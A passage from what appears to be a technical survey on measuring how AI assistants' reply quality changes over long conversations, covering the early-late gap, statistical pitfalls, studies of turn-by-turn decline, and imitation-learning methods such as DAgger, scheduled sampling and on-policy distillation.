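The *early-late gap* is the average quality of an assistant's replies in an early part of a conversation minus the average in a late part, so a positive gap means that quality fell. An average over the whole conversation doesn't show this change. Harder questions, longer inputs or a biased judge can each produce a gap even if the assistant's own mistakes don't contribute to it.

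### Computing the gap

The calculation needs a score for every reply. In *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026), for example, patients ask questions on an online forum, and GPT-4o scores each model's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a physician's answer. The score has to mean the same thing at every turn. The evaluator also has to decide whether a reply that builds correctly on an earlier mistake counts as right, as it did in the running-sum experiment.

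The early and late windows can have fixed turn numbers, such as turns 2–4 and 17–19, or relative positions, such as the second fifth and the last fifth. Fixed turn numbers keep the amount of earlier conversation comparable, but an eight-turn conversation has no late window. Relative positions include nearly every conversation, but the last fifth is one turn in a short conversation and ten turns in a long one. The last fifth also often consists of goodbyes. Evaluators should choose the windows before looking at the scores, since anyone who tries enough pairs will find a large gap by chance.

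If Eᵢ is the average early score in conversation i and Lᵢ the average late score, the gap over N conversations is

G = (1/N) × Σ (Eᵢ − Lᵢ).

The subtraction is done within each conversation because some conversations score higher than others throughout. Suppose 100 short conversations score 60 at every turn and 100 long ones score 80 at every turn. Pooling all replies gives an early average of 70 and a late average of 80, because only the long conversations reach the late window. Quality seems to rise by 10 points, although it didn't change in any conversation.

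Averaging within each conversation first also gives every conversation the same weight, however many replies it contributes, and this can change the average. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, the average effect of replacing a single reply was 0.148 with conversations weighted equally and 0.110 with replacements weighted equally.

To estimate the uncertainty, one can draw N conversations at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap. The middle 95% of the gaps from 10,000 such samples form a 95% interval. For a plain average, G ± 1.96 × s/√N gives nearly the same interval, where s is the standard deviation of the differences Eᵢ − Lᵢ. With s = 30 and 200 conversations, the interval extends about 4 points on either side of G.

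Resampling single replies would usually give the wrong confidence interval, because replies in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions per passage. Grouping the questions by passage gave a standard error of 1.34 points, while treating them as independent gave 0.44. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If several conversations use the same task, the evaluator should resample whole tasks.

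### What a single gap can hide

A slope is an alternative to the gap. It comes from fitting a straight line to the scores and gives the change per turn. It uses every turn instead of two windows, but neither number shows the shape of the decline. Here are three invented assistants, each followed for 20 turns, with turns 2–4 as the early window and turns 17–19 as the late one:

| | Turn 3 | Turn 8 | Turn 13 | Turn 18 | Gap | Slope per turn |
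|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 80 | 76 | 72 | 68 | 12 | −0.80 |
| Sudden drop after turn 5 | 80 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 12 | −0.68 |
| Sudden drop after turn 15 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 68 | 12 | −0.68 |

All three assistants have a gap of 12, and the two with a sudden drop also have the same slope. The assistant that drops after turn 5 has reached a plateau. If the plateau holds, its score at turn 40 will still be 68, but its fitted line predicts about 51. An evaluator needs the full turn curve, which is the average score at every turn, to see whether quality is still falling. The earlier two-state model with recovery can explain a plateau but not an accelerating decline.

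The average at each turn can also hide differences between conversations. A fall from 80 to 68 may mean that every conversation got 12 points worse, or that 15% of them collapsed to zero and the rest didn't change. Measuring the time to first failure helps distinguish these cases. The evaluator sets a threshold for failure and records, at each turn, what share of the conversations that haven't yet failed do so. A conversation that ends without a failure is counted only through its last turn.

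The rate of first failures covers only conversations with no earlier failure, so earlier failures can't explain a rise in it. The rise may come from longer inputs, harder questions or earlier flaws too small to count as failures. The measure ignores recovery, so a model that fails once and corrects itself looks the same as one that never recovers.

Munnangi and Savage also compare the error rate after a wrong answer with the rate after a right one. Compounding can make the first rate higher, but so can differences in difficulty between conversations. Suppose half of all conversations carry a 2% risk of error at every turn, the other half carry a 30% risk, and no error affects any later turn. The error rate is then 28% after a wrong answer and 14% after a right one, because a wrong answer is more likely to come from a hard conversation.

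### Why held-out loss doesn't show drift

Researchers often report a model's loss by position in a text, which looks like a ready-made early-late comparison. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) takes the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th as a rough measure of how much a model learns from its context. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reverse the sign and average over 21 positions at each end:

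score = average loss at positions 40–60 − average loss at positions 490–510.

A positive score means that later tokens were easier to predict. This is common, because 500 tokens of an article reveal more about its subject, names and style than 50 do.

Measuring loss by position in recorded text uses teacher forcing, so the model's own mistakes never reach its input. The loss can therefore fall with position even as the model gets worse at continuing its own text. Splitting the loss by turn doesn't change this. For example, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports how well models that simulate users predict each message in recorded conversations. A person wrote the two messages before the third, so the result for the third message doesn't show how well the model would do after writing those two itself.

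Even as a measure of context use, the score needs careful interpretation because, as Kapl and colleagues point out, a change in either window can alter it. In their main comparison, a model that runs its text through some of its layers twice improved more from early to late than an ordinary model, but its loss was higher both early on and at the end of the text. The same problem affects the early-late gap in conversations, so evaluators should report both averages along with the difference.

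Positions may also differ in difficulty. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) handles this by shifting each training text by a random amount and moving whatever runs off one end to the other. Every position is then equally hard on average, so a lower loss at token 100 than at token 90 shows that the extra context helped. The turns of a conversation can't be shifted this way, because a reply like "Yes, the later one, please" makes no sense as an opening message.

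### Other causes of a gap

Answers late in a conversation may be worse because the questions are harder. An airline customer may start by asking for a departure time and end by disputing a refund. A tester can shuffle independent requests so that each comes early in some conversations and late in others. If the requests depend on each other, the tester needs one of the comparisons described below.

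Long conversations are also a selected group. All 238 of Munnangi and Savage's test conversations contain at least three questions, but only 109 have a fourth, 61 a fifth and 40 a sixth. People whose problem is still unsolved have more reason to keep writing. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated conversation stops once the simulated user has reported reaching its goal twice in a row, so the late turns come mostly from conversations in which progress was slow. Taking the difference between the early and late parts of each conversation keeps these cases from distorting the average level, but the gap still describes only conversations long enough to have a late window. Running every conversation for the same number of turns avoids this, but some of those turns will be artificial.

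The input grows with every turn, and length can lower quality even if every earlier reply is correct. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) separates the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. In one test, a model answers the same final question after histories of different lengths. In another, only the content of the previous turn changes, and it is either correct but unrelated, wrong and unrelated, or wrong and related. Length didn't fully explain the decline, and related errors clearly lowered quality.

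A long input may also lose its beginning. In *OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants that watch a user's video, the software deletes the oldest history when the context is full. One model could hold only about 380 seconds of video. If the user stated a goal in the first minute, the model may answer wrongly in the tenth only because the goal is no longer in its context.

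Low scores in the first turn can hide a later decline. Gong and colleagues' AI judge gave 16 of their 17 models lower empathy scores in the first two turns than later on, perhaps because an opening message gives the assistant little to respond to. If scores rise by 10 points after the opening and then fall by 10, comparing the first turn with the last shows no gap. A safer comparison starts the early window at the second or third turn and reports the first turn separately.

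Finally, a judge may prefer long answers. Suppose it adds one point for every 50 extra words, and replies grow from 150 words to 300 over a conversation. The late scores will be 3 points too high relative to the early ones, which would hide a true decline of 3 points. Sun and colleagues' scoring rules reduce this bias by penalizing redundant information. An evaluator can also pad some replies with harmless filler and check whether their scores change.

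Using a second judge is useful, but both judges may share a bias. In Sun and colleagues' check, the scores of three AI judges correlated at roughly 0.8 or higher, but judges that share a preference for long replies would also agree with each other. A judge's bias distorts the early-late gap only if it differs between early and late turns. When Gong and colleagues switched judges, the average scores fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100. They call this a general offset, which would cancel in an early-late gap. But the change in empathy scores ranged from −61 to +31 across the models and settings they tested, with only about four conversations in each, so they have too little data to support that claim.

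### Own history and expert history

The most informative comparison runs the model twice on the same conversations. In one run, the model's own earlier replies stay in its history. In the other, an expert's replies take their place, and the model writes only the reply to be scored. Here is an invented example:

| Model's average score | Early | Late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 80 | 68 | 12 |
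| Expert history | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The model still loses 5 points when its history contains the expert's replies. Harder questions, longer inputs or other causes must explain this loss, because that history contains none of the model's own mistakes. The remaining 7 points are attributable to the model's own history if the two runs are otherwise matched. To get a separate interval for these 7 points, the evaluator computes the difference between the two gaps in each conversation and resamples whole conversations.

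The two histories are identical at the first reply, so a difference in scores there beyond chance means something is wrong with the set-up. If the early scores differ because the early window starts after the first reply, the calculation still works, but it measures only how much the effect grows after that window.

The runs are rarely fully matched. In Munnangi and Savage's data, GPT-5's answers averaged 386 words and the physicians' 62. After five replies, the model's own history has about 1,900 words of answers and the expert history about 300, so length could account for part of the 7-point difference. An expert's early reply may also contain a fact that answers a later question. Shortening the model's replies, or rewriting the expert's to match the model's style and usual length, would make the comparison fairer.

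The 7 points are also a net effect, because earlier replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes. The same figure could come from 10 points of harm and 3 of help. The difference can also be negative, as it was for three of Munnangi and Savage's five models, which scored lower with the physicians' replies in their history.

Sun and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call teacher forcing, on open models. Before a model answered a question about the video, they replaced all its earlier replies with correct reference answers. Scores improved in some tasks, but they write that the improvement was "not always obvious". They also noticed that the models quickly copied the format of the reference answers, which were shorter than the models' usual ones. Since the scoring rules penalize redundancy, some of the improvement may come from shorter answers rather than from the absence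 of earlier errors.

The results are averages per task, not per turn, so they don't show whether the effect of correcting the history grows as a conversation goes on. Averaging also understates the effect on later turns, because the first answer has no history to correct. If correct history adds 8 points to each of the last three answers in a four-turn task, the average rises by only 6.

### User messages that no longer fit

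Changing the assistant's replies can make the user's recorded messages meaningless. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studies conversations in which one person asks questions about a text that only the other can see. In one, the questioner asks for a band's first song, hears that it was "Punch in the Face", and asks, "How did it fare?" If a model instead replies that it can't answer the first question, the "it" in the second question no longer refers to anything.

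Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations after putting a model's own answers into the history, and found that 23% of the questions no longer worked. In 44% of these cases, a word like "it" had lost its meaning. In 39%, the question didn't fit the conversation, for example because it mentioned something that the new answer had left out. In the other 17%, the question still made sense but now had a different correct answer.

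The direction of the bias depends on whom the users were talking to when the conversations were recorded. If they were replying to a human expert, some of their messages won't fit the model's own history, which makes that history look more harmful than it is. If they were replying to the model, some messages won't fit the expert history instead, and the harm looks too small. In the invented example, suppose the users were talking to an expert, 10% of late messages don't fit the model's own history, and the model loses 30 points on each of them. These mismatched messages then account for 3 of the 7 points.

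Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions with software that detects when a word such as "it" no longer refers to the intended thing and replaces the word with the intended name. In a manual check, the software had detected 72% of the invalid questions. The best model had scored 67.7 with human answers in its history and 61.2 with its own, and the repair raised the second score only to 61.9. Either broken references caused little of the drop, or the software missed too many of the questions that caused it.

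Sun and colleagues avoid much of the problem by how they design their tasks. A person making a latte could start with the espresso or the milk, so the instructions tell the model which order to follow. The next clip then fits any reply that follows the instructions, though it can still clash with a badly wrong one. Another option is to remove from both runs any messages that no longer fit, as long as whoever selects them doesn't see the scores.

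In a live test, an expert answers the early turns in a randomly chosen half of the conversations, and the model answers them in the other half. The model then writes the late replies in both. Users respond to what the assistant actually wrote, so the messages stay coherent. But the two halves contain different conversations, so the test needs more of them, and users may ask different questions after good answers than after bad ones. If the users are simulated, their own drift could also cause differences in the late replies.

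### Adding a human baseline

A human baseline repeats the expert-history run with people, instead of the model, writing the late replies. The same judge scores them, preferably without knowing who wrote which. If human agents in the invented example score 88 early and 85 late, their gap is 3. The model's gap of 12 then splits into 7 points from its own history, 3 that people lose as well, and 2 left over, which could come from a weakness such as trouble with long inputs.

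This split assumes that a question that lowers a person's score by 3 points also lowers the model's by 3, which is only roughly true. People also get tired, and if their scores are near the top of the scale, they have little room to improve. Still, the baseline can prevent a serious mistake. If people's scores fall by 12 points on the same turns, there is no reason yet to attribute the model's decline to its own history.

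Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used human-written replies as a baseline in a scripted negotiation exercise. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to each of 23 human-written replies, excluding the greeting, and 38 people rated both versions. The model's ratings fell over the exercise while the human ones rose slightly, and the researchers estimated the difference between the two slopes. Because both versions were written for the same points in the script, a harder scene late in the exercise would affect both.

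The slopes differed by a statistically significant 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale. But the 874 ratings covered only 23 pairs of replies from one scenario, and the analysis allowed for differences between raters but not between replies. A few weak replies near the end could therefore look like a trend. The share of raters who preferred the model's reply, calculated once per turn, showed no significant trend.

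### What a report should state

Miller recommends giving the number of independent groups and the standard error next to every average. For an early-late comparison, readers need at least the following:

- how each reply was scored, who or what judged it, and whether a mistake carried over from an earlier turn counts again
- which turns make up each window, whether the first turn is included, and whether the choice came before the results
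- the early and late averages, the gap, and an interval from resampling whole conversations
- the average score at every turn, with the number of conversations that reached it and the reasons why the others ended
- whose replies were in the history, whether the users responded to those replies, and whether the software removed any earlier text
- the typical length of early and late replies
- for any claim that the model's own mistakes caused the decline, the scores with expert history and how closely the two runs matched

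## What early and late comparisons have found

Researchers have scored quality turn by turn for systems ranging from 2019 booking assistants to models released in 2026. Quality falls at every turn in some cases, drops after the first reply and then stays level in others, and sometimes rises. Most of these studies didn't also test the model with an expert's replies in the history in place of its own, so they can't show how much of a decline comes from the model's own mistakes.

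### Errors that carry over by definition

The steepest decline comes from the booking assistants that preceded large language models. These typically kept a form of everything the customer had asked for so far, such as a four-star hotel in the east of the city, and updated it after each message. In *Dialog State Tracking*, Gao, Sethi and colleagues (2019) used 1,000 recorded conversations to test a program that fills in this form. The form had 37 fields, and a turn counted as wrong if any field was wrong.

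| Turn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turns | 23.9% | 38.3% | 61.5% | 76.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 959 | 811 | 475 | 280 | 153 |

Much of this rise comes from how turns are scored. A wrong entry stays on the form until the program corrects it, so a mistake about the hotel's location at turn 2 can make every later turn count as wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main cause.

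The share of forms that are still correct gives a rough idea of whether new mistakes also became more common. It shrinks by 18% to 27% from each turn to the next, up to turn 9. A program that got 76.1% of forms right at turn 1, spoiled 22% of the remaining correct ones at every later turn, and never corrected anything would have 10.4% right at turn 9, which is also the real figure. The curve therefore fits a constant error rate without repair, as in LeCun's formula, and gives no sign that one mistake leads to another. The calculation is rough because corrections can hide new mistakes and later forms have more entries to get wrong.

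Short memory may also cause late decline in older systems. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied chat models that played characters in a fantasy game and sometimes took on their partner's role. One model, playing a guest who meets a thief, said, "I am your thief!" Human raters found such mix-ups in 6.5% of one model's replies and 1.3% of human replies.

This model's input was limited to the last 128 tokens, so its character's description was cut off as the conversation grew. A version with a limit of 1,024 tokens, enough for the whole context, did no better, with mix-ups in 7.4% of replies. The percentages combine all turns, so they don't show whether mix-ups became more frequent as the conversation went on, but they suggest that losing the description wasn't the main cause.

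### A sharp drop, then a floor

The medical test by Munnangi and Savage uses real follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients. Five models answered the questions in order, with their own earlier answers in the conversation history. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answers 4–6 | Answer 7 and later |
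|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 43.8 |
| Answers per model | 238 | 238 | 238 | 210 | 24 |

All five models got worse between the first and third answers, and then their averages changed by less than 2.5 points. GPT-5 lost about eight points per answer at first. If it had kept falling at that rate, its fourth to sixth answers would have averaged about 45 instead of 61. The last column has too few answers to show whether quality fell again, since GPT-5's 95% interval there runs from about 48 to 71.

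The size of the gap depends heavily on where the early window starts. With answers 4–6 as the late window, GPT-5's gap is 13.8 points if the early window is the first answer and 2.9 points if it is the second. Quality also varies widely within conversations, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku gave at least one fully correct answer and one completely wrong one in 28% of its conversations.

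The earlier two-state model also predicts a quick fall to a floor when runs slip and recover often, so the shape of the decline alone doesn't rule out harm from the models' own mistakes. The run that put physicians' replies in the history in place of the models' own is more informative. GPT-5's third answer scored 50.0 in that run, nine points lower than with its own replies. GPT-4o lost 4.8 points and Llama lost 4.4. Gemini gained 2.9 points, which could be chance. Only Claude Haiku improved significantly, by 3.6 points, a small part of its 25-point fall.

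Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder follow-up questions, and that a model's own earlier answers often help it. The patients wrote their follow-ups in response to the physicians, so any that didn't fit the model's own replies should have lowered scores in the run that used those replies. This possible bias works against the conclusion, which makes the conclusion stronger. Another possible bias favors it. The physicians' replies were short, and a model that copied their brevity might leave out a safety warning, in which case the answer loses at least half the points. Some of GPT-5's nine-point loss may come from such omissions.

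The difficulty of the questions accounts for only part of the drop in quality that remains after the history is corrected. Some follow-ups are hardly questions. A patient may write "That makes sense", and the physician may reply with a warning that the patient didn't ask for. A model that doesn't give the same warning loses points. Models may also have trouble working out what a follow-up refers to.

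*CAsT 2019* (Dalton, Xiong and Callan, 2020) describes a search-engine contest that could isolate this last problem. Each conversation was a fixed series of questions, such as "What is throat cancer?" followed by "Is it treatable?" The organizers rewrote every question to stand on its own, as in "Is throat cancer treatable?" If quality falls with the original questions but not with the rewritten ones, the system has trouble using context. If it falls equally with both, the later questions are probably harder. The questions never depended on a system's answers, so an early mistake couldn't make a later question meaningless. Rewriting the patients' follow-ups in the same way would help explain the drop in the medical test.

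One of the medical results does look like compounding. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of 6.1. The other models' ratios were between 1.9 and 4.2. Munnangi and Savage call this a cascade, but differences in difficulty between conversations can produce the same pattern. If a tenth of conversations had a 60% risk of error at every turn and the rest had a 5% risk, the error rate would be 36% after a wrong answer and 7% after a correct one, even if no error caused another. GPT-5 also did worse when its own replies were replaced by physicians' replies, which is hard to explain if its earlier mistakes caused most of its later ones.

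### A widening gap to human replies

In the negotiation exercise that Lu and colleagues studied, the gap in ratings between the human-written replies and the model's widened, almost entirely because the human replies improved. The fitted slopes imply that the human replies gained about 0.027 points per turn while the model's lost only about 0.002, which over the whole exercise is a gain of 0.6 points and a loss of 0.04 on a five-point scale. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as a significant degradation of the model's replies. The ratings for naturalness and for fit with the conversation follow the same pattern, and the model's replies even became slightly more interesting.

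The script may have favored the human-written replies, because its author wrote the buyer's lines to follow them, and those lines sometimes clash with the model's replies. At turn 12, the human-written seller offers a free consultant for two weeks, while the model's seller refuses to give discounts. The buyer then thanks the seller for the suggestion. Only 5% of raters preferred the model's reply there. The model could see the buyer's next line when it wrote its reply, so the clash is partly the model's failure. At turn 19, where both sellers name their lowest price and the buyer's next line fits either version, 68% preferred the model's reply.

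Lu and colleagues also tested three other exercises of more than 30 turns each, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The human replies again improved, by 0.019 points per turn. The per-turn change for the model's replies was 0.017 points lower, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.067). The judge generally preferred the human replies, and this preference didn't grow over the conversation. The second experiment therefore gives only weak support for a widening gap. Neither experiment varied whose replies were in the history, so they can't show that the model's earlier mistakes caused later ones.

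### A dip and a partial recovery

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that listen and reply in speech, using three-turn conversations. GPT-4o Realtime, one of the ten, scored the models' replies against a checklist. It also scored replies recorded by people.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, average of ten models | 78.5 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Quality, people | 67.4 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
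| Content density, average of ten models | 85 | 75 | 71 |
| Content density, people | 81 | 75 | 70 |

*Content density* is the percentage of words that belong to clauses the judge labels essential. All ten models scored lower at the second turn than at the first, though GPT-4o Realtime lost only 0.2 points. Seven then improved at the third turn, but only two ended above their first-turn score.

The judge used a different checklist for each turn, so a stricter one at turn 2 could have caused the dip. The human baseline scores stayed level, which makes this less likely. The models probably had some trouble when they first had to take earlier turns into account.

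Du and colleagues argue that the models then recovered by giving longer replies with less content. The evidence for this is weak, because people's replies became less dense by nearly as much, and the models whose density fell most weren't the ones that recovered. Between the second and third turns, GPT-4o Realtime's density fell by 15 points, more than any other model's, and its quality fell too. GLM-4-Voice gained 11 points in quality while losing less than three in density.

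Longer replies may also have been overrated. In separate comparisons of two replies, GPT-4o Realtime chose the longer one 57% of the time. Three turns are too few to tell whether the models would have kept recovering, leveled off or declined again.

### Scores that rise after the opening

The *Enjoy Your Talk* benchmark by Gong and colleagues covers newer models and somewhat longer conversations. It contains 3,400 simulated conversations with 17 models. The conversations average about eight turns and run to ten at most. Two of the benchmark's measures have names that suggest change over time, but only one measures it.

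The *warm-up effect* is the average empathy score in the first two turns minus the average from the third turn on, so it compares early turns with late ones. *Drift* is based on the model's guess, at each turn, about what the user wants. It is one minus the cosine similarity between that guess and the user's true intent, averaged over all turns, so a model that misreads the user equally badly from beginning to end has high drift. With one of the two sets of user profiles, drift ranged from 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.67 for Seed-2.0-Lite, but these averages don't show whether either model got worse as the dialogue went on.

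Empathy scores rose after the opening in 16 of the 17 models, by 0.3 to 14.9 points out of 100. The Qwen3.5 models gained 9 to 15 points, the Gemma-4 models 9 to 12, and the two Claude models 0.3 to 9. Only GPT-5.5's scores fell, by 12.6 points with one set of user profiles and 8.5 with the other.

Scores for how human the replies sounded followed a different pattern. Gemma and Claude tended to improve after the opening, while Qwen3.5 and Seed got slightly worse. Whether a model family improves or declines over a conversation can therefore depend on which quality the judge scores.

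Part of the rise in empathy scores probably comes from the judge. When five people rated 59 of the replies, the judge's empathy scores were 3.6 points higher than theirs in early turns and 10 points higher in late ones. Subtracting this 6.4-point difference would erase the gain for two models with one set of user profiles and for three with the other, and would make GPT-5.5's decline larger. The correction is rough because the sample was small and the people could see the judge's scores while rating.

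Gong and colleagues regard GPT-5.5's decline as real and attribute its low empathy scores to frequent refusals and task-focused replies. The stopping rule may have added to the decline, since it leaves mostly slow conversations in the late turns. GPT-5.5 had the lowest goal completion rates (77% and 52.5% with the two sets of profiles), so its late average may depend especially heavily on conversations that went badly.

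### Compounding or a one-time cost

None of these declines clearly speeds up, although a decline should speed up at first if each mistake makes others more likely. If quality instead falls because the model has to start using earlier turns, it should drop once and then stay level. The medical scores fit this pattern best, although harder follow-up questions may account for much of the drop. The dip in the speech test also fits, as does GPT-4o's early loss in the programming conversations of Ma and colleagues. The form-filling program's errors did accumulate, but at a roughly constant rate.

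Among these studies, only the medical one directly measured the effect of a model's own replies. It found significant harm in one of five models, where the replies accounted for about a seventh of the decline. This is much weaker evidence for compounding than Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment.

The difference may be partly due to length. In the earlier example where every mistake raises later error rates, a researcher would need about 3,800 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3% over the first ten steps, at the usual 5% significance level. About 90 would be enough to detect the rise to 13% by step 40. Studies of conversations with three to ten turns can therefore rule out rapid compounding but could easily miss slow compounding.

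## Training on the sequences the model itself produces

ALVINN's steering task had a formula for generating examples of recovery, but few other tasks do. The usual alternative is to let the learner act, then either have an expert or a stronger model correct it in the situations it reaches, or give it a score for the final result.

### DAgger

The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), from Ross and colleagues. It works in rounds:

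1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behavior cloning.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner stays in control during step 2, and the expert only labels the states. In an optional version, the expert takes over at randomly chosen steps, and the share of these steps shrinks toward zero over the rounds. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

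In the earlier example of a bad road with an exit at every step, the learner drove past the exits because no recording showed one. The learner takes the bad road in 10% of runs, so it has an 88% chance of reaching that road at least once in 20 runs. The expert then labels the states on that road "take the exit", and the next policy can learn to do so.

### The no-regret argument

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, the study of learners that must choose a policy before they find out which situations it will face. Let πᵢ be the policy in round i, and let ℓᵢ(π) be the error rate that a policy π would have on the states πᵢ visits. After N rounds,

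average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

On the left, each policy is evaluated on the states it reaches itself. On the right, ε_N is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the data from all the rounds. The last term, γ_N, is an upper bound on the average regret, which in online learning means the gap to that best-fitting policy, not to the expert. A method is *no-regret* if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows.

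Retraining on all the data so far can have this property because each new round is a smaller share of the data than the one before. The hundredth round is only 1% of the data, so the policies trained before and after it are nearly the same. The earlier policy therefore does almost as well on that round as the policy trained on it.

If the average over rounds is at most ε_N + γ_N, then at least one policy does that well on its own states. The earlier bound uTε′ uses exactly this kind of error rate, so for that policy

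J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

Ross and colleagues show that the γ_N part stays below a constant if the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT. With T = 100, u = 3 and a combined error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 3. For a cloned policy with a 1% error rate on the expert's states, the quadratic bound is 100, which guarantees nothing.

The bound is linear in T if u stays constant, but quadratic again if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This holds for regularized linear models but not for neural networks.

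ε_N isn't guaranteed to be small, either. In the earlier traffic-light example, the learner's camera couldn't make out the light. Even if an expert labeled every state the car reaches, the car would still make the wrong choice about half the time, because nothing in its input shows whether to brake.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A linear model steered based on a shrunken screen image, and a person served as the expert. As in Bagnell's driving game, more recordings didn't help behavior cloning, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method that chose at random among the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about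 twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so no recording showed Mario standing right up against one. The cloned policy often got stuck in that position. Under DAgger, Mario got stuck in early rounds too, but the planner labeled those states and later policies learned to get free. The average distance per stage reached 2,980, out of a possible 4,250 or so. It was slightly higher, at 3,030, when the planner controlled Mario for half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner's help made the data more varied by freeing Mario sooner.

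The third task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the image of each letter and the model's prediction for the previous one.

| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| Correct previous letter given in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

The second row is teacher forcing, and DAgger removed about one in nine of its errors, a modest gain compared with the games. In this task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input because the image of the next letter stays the same. Little covariate shift can therefore build up.

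### What the labels cost

Twenty rounds of 5,000 states in the Mario game require 100,000 labels. A planning program can supply them easily, but a person labeling at game speed, five states a second, would need about five and a half hours. Training in the kart game took about 20,000 labels, or just over an hour at the same rate. For an airline assistant, a support agent has to write a whole reply for each label.

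The learner also needs somewhere to make mistakes safely. The game puts the kart back in the middle of the track after a fall, but a car on a highway can't be reset, and an airline wouldn't let a half-trained assistant rebook real customers just to collect its errors. An expert who is ready to take over reduces the danger, but taking over also keeps the learner from reaching some of the states it needs to train on. A simulator avoids the danger, though simulated customers introduce other problems.

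Experts may also give poor labels in strange states. A driver normally feels how the car responds and adjusts, but someone who labels pictures while the learner steers gets no such feedback. A support agent may never have seen a conversation in which the assistant promised an impossible refund, and two agents may disagree about what to write next, which gives the learner contradictory examples in the states where it most needs clear ones.

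### Scheduled sampling

The scheduled sampling method of Bengio and colleagues (2015) takes its targets from recorded text, because there was no practical way at the time to have an expert continue every odd partial sentence a language model might write. At each position in training, the model receives as input either the correct previous word or one it has sampled itself, but the target is always the next recorded word. Training begins with only correct words as input and gradually switches to the model's own. *Chained Predictions Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that an untrained model's guesses are so inaccurate that using them from the start would do harm.

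The method contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest. But Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the method's objective is *inconsistent*, meaning that the model may not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data.

A two-word example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of an agent's recorded replies are "Yes, certainly" and half are "No, sorry". Teacher forcing teaches the model the right pairs because it always supplies the recorded first word. If the model draws its own first word instead, it will sometimes draw "Yes" when the recorded reply is "No, sorry", and the training target after "Yes" is then "sorry". When the model always draws its own first word, "certainly" and "sorry" follow "Yes" equally often, so it learns to ignore the first word. When it draws its own first word half the time, it learns to follow "Yes"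 with "sorry" in a quarter of cases.

DAgger doesn't have this flaw, because the expert's label depends on the learner's actual state. Someone who has to continue "Yes" will write "certainly". *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) also cites a 2017 finding that scheduled sampling can't distinguish an isolated error from one that causes more errors.

Ranzato and colleagues instead used sequence-level training, in which the model writes a whole sequence, a formula scores it against a reference text, and training makes the words of high-scoring sequences more likely. This removes the mismatched targets, but a single score for a long text gives the model little information about any one word.

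### On-policy distillation

A strong language model can now do the expert's job in DAgger. In *distillation*, a smaller or weaker *student* model learns from a *teacher* model. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses each token. Agarwal and colleagues developed this approach for language models in 2024. Their method mixes texts written by the student with texts written by the teacher, according to *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Use of the approach spread after Thinking Machines published *On-Policy Distillation* in 2025. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on models including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as signs of this wider use.

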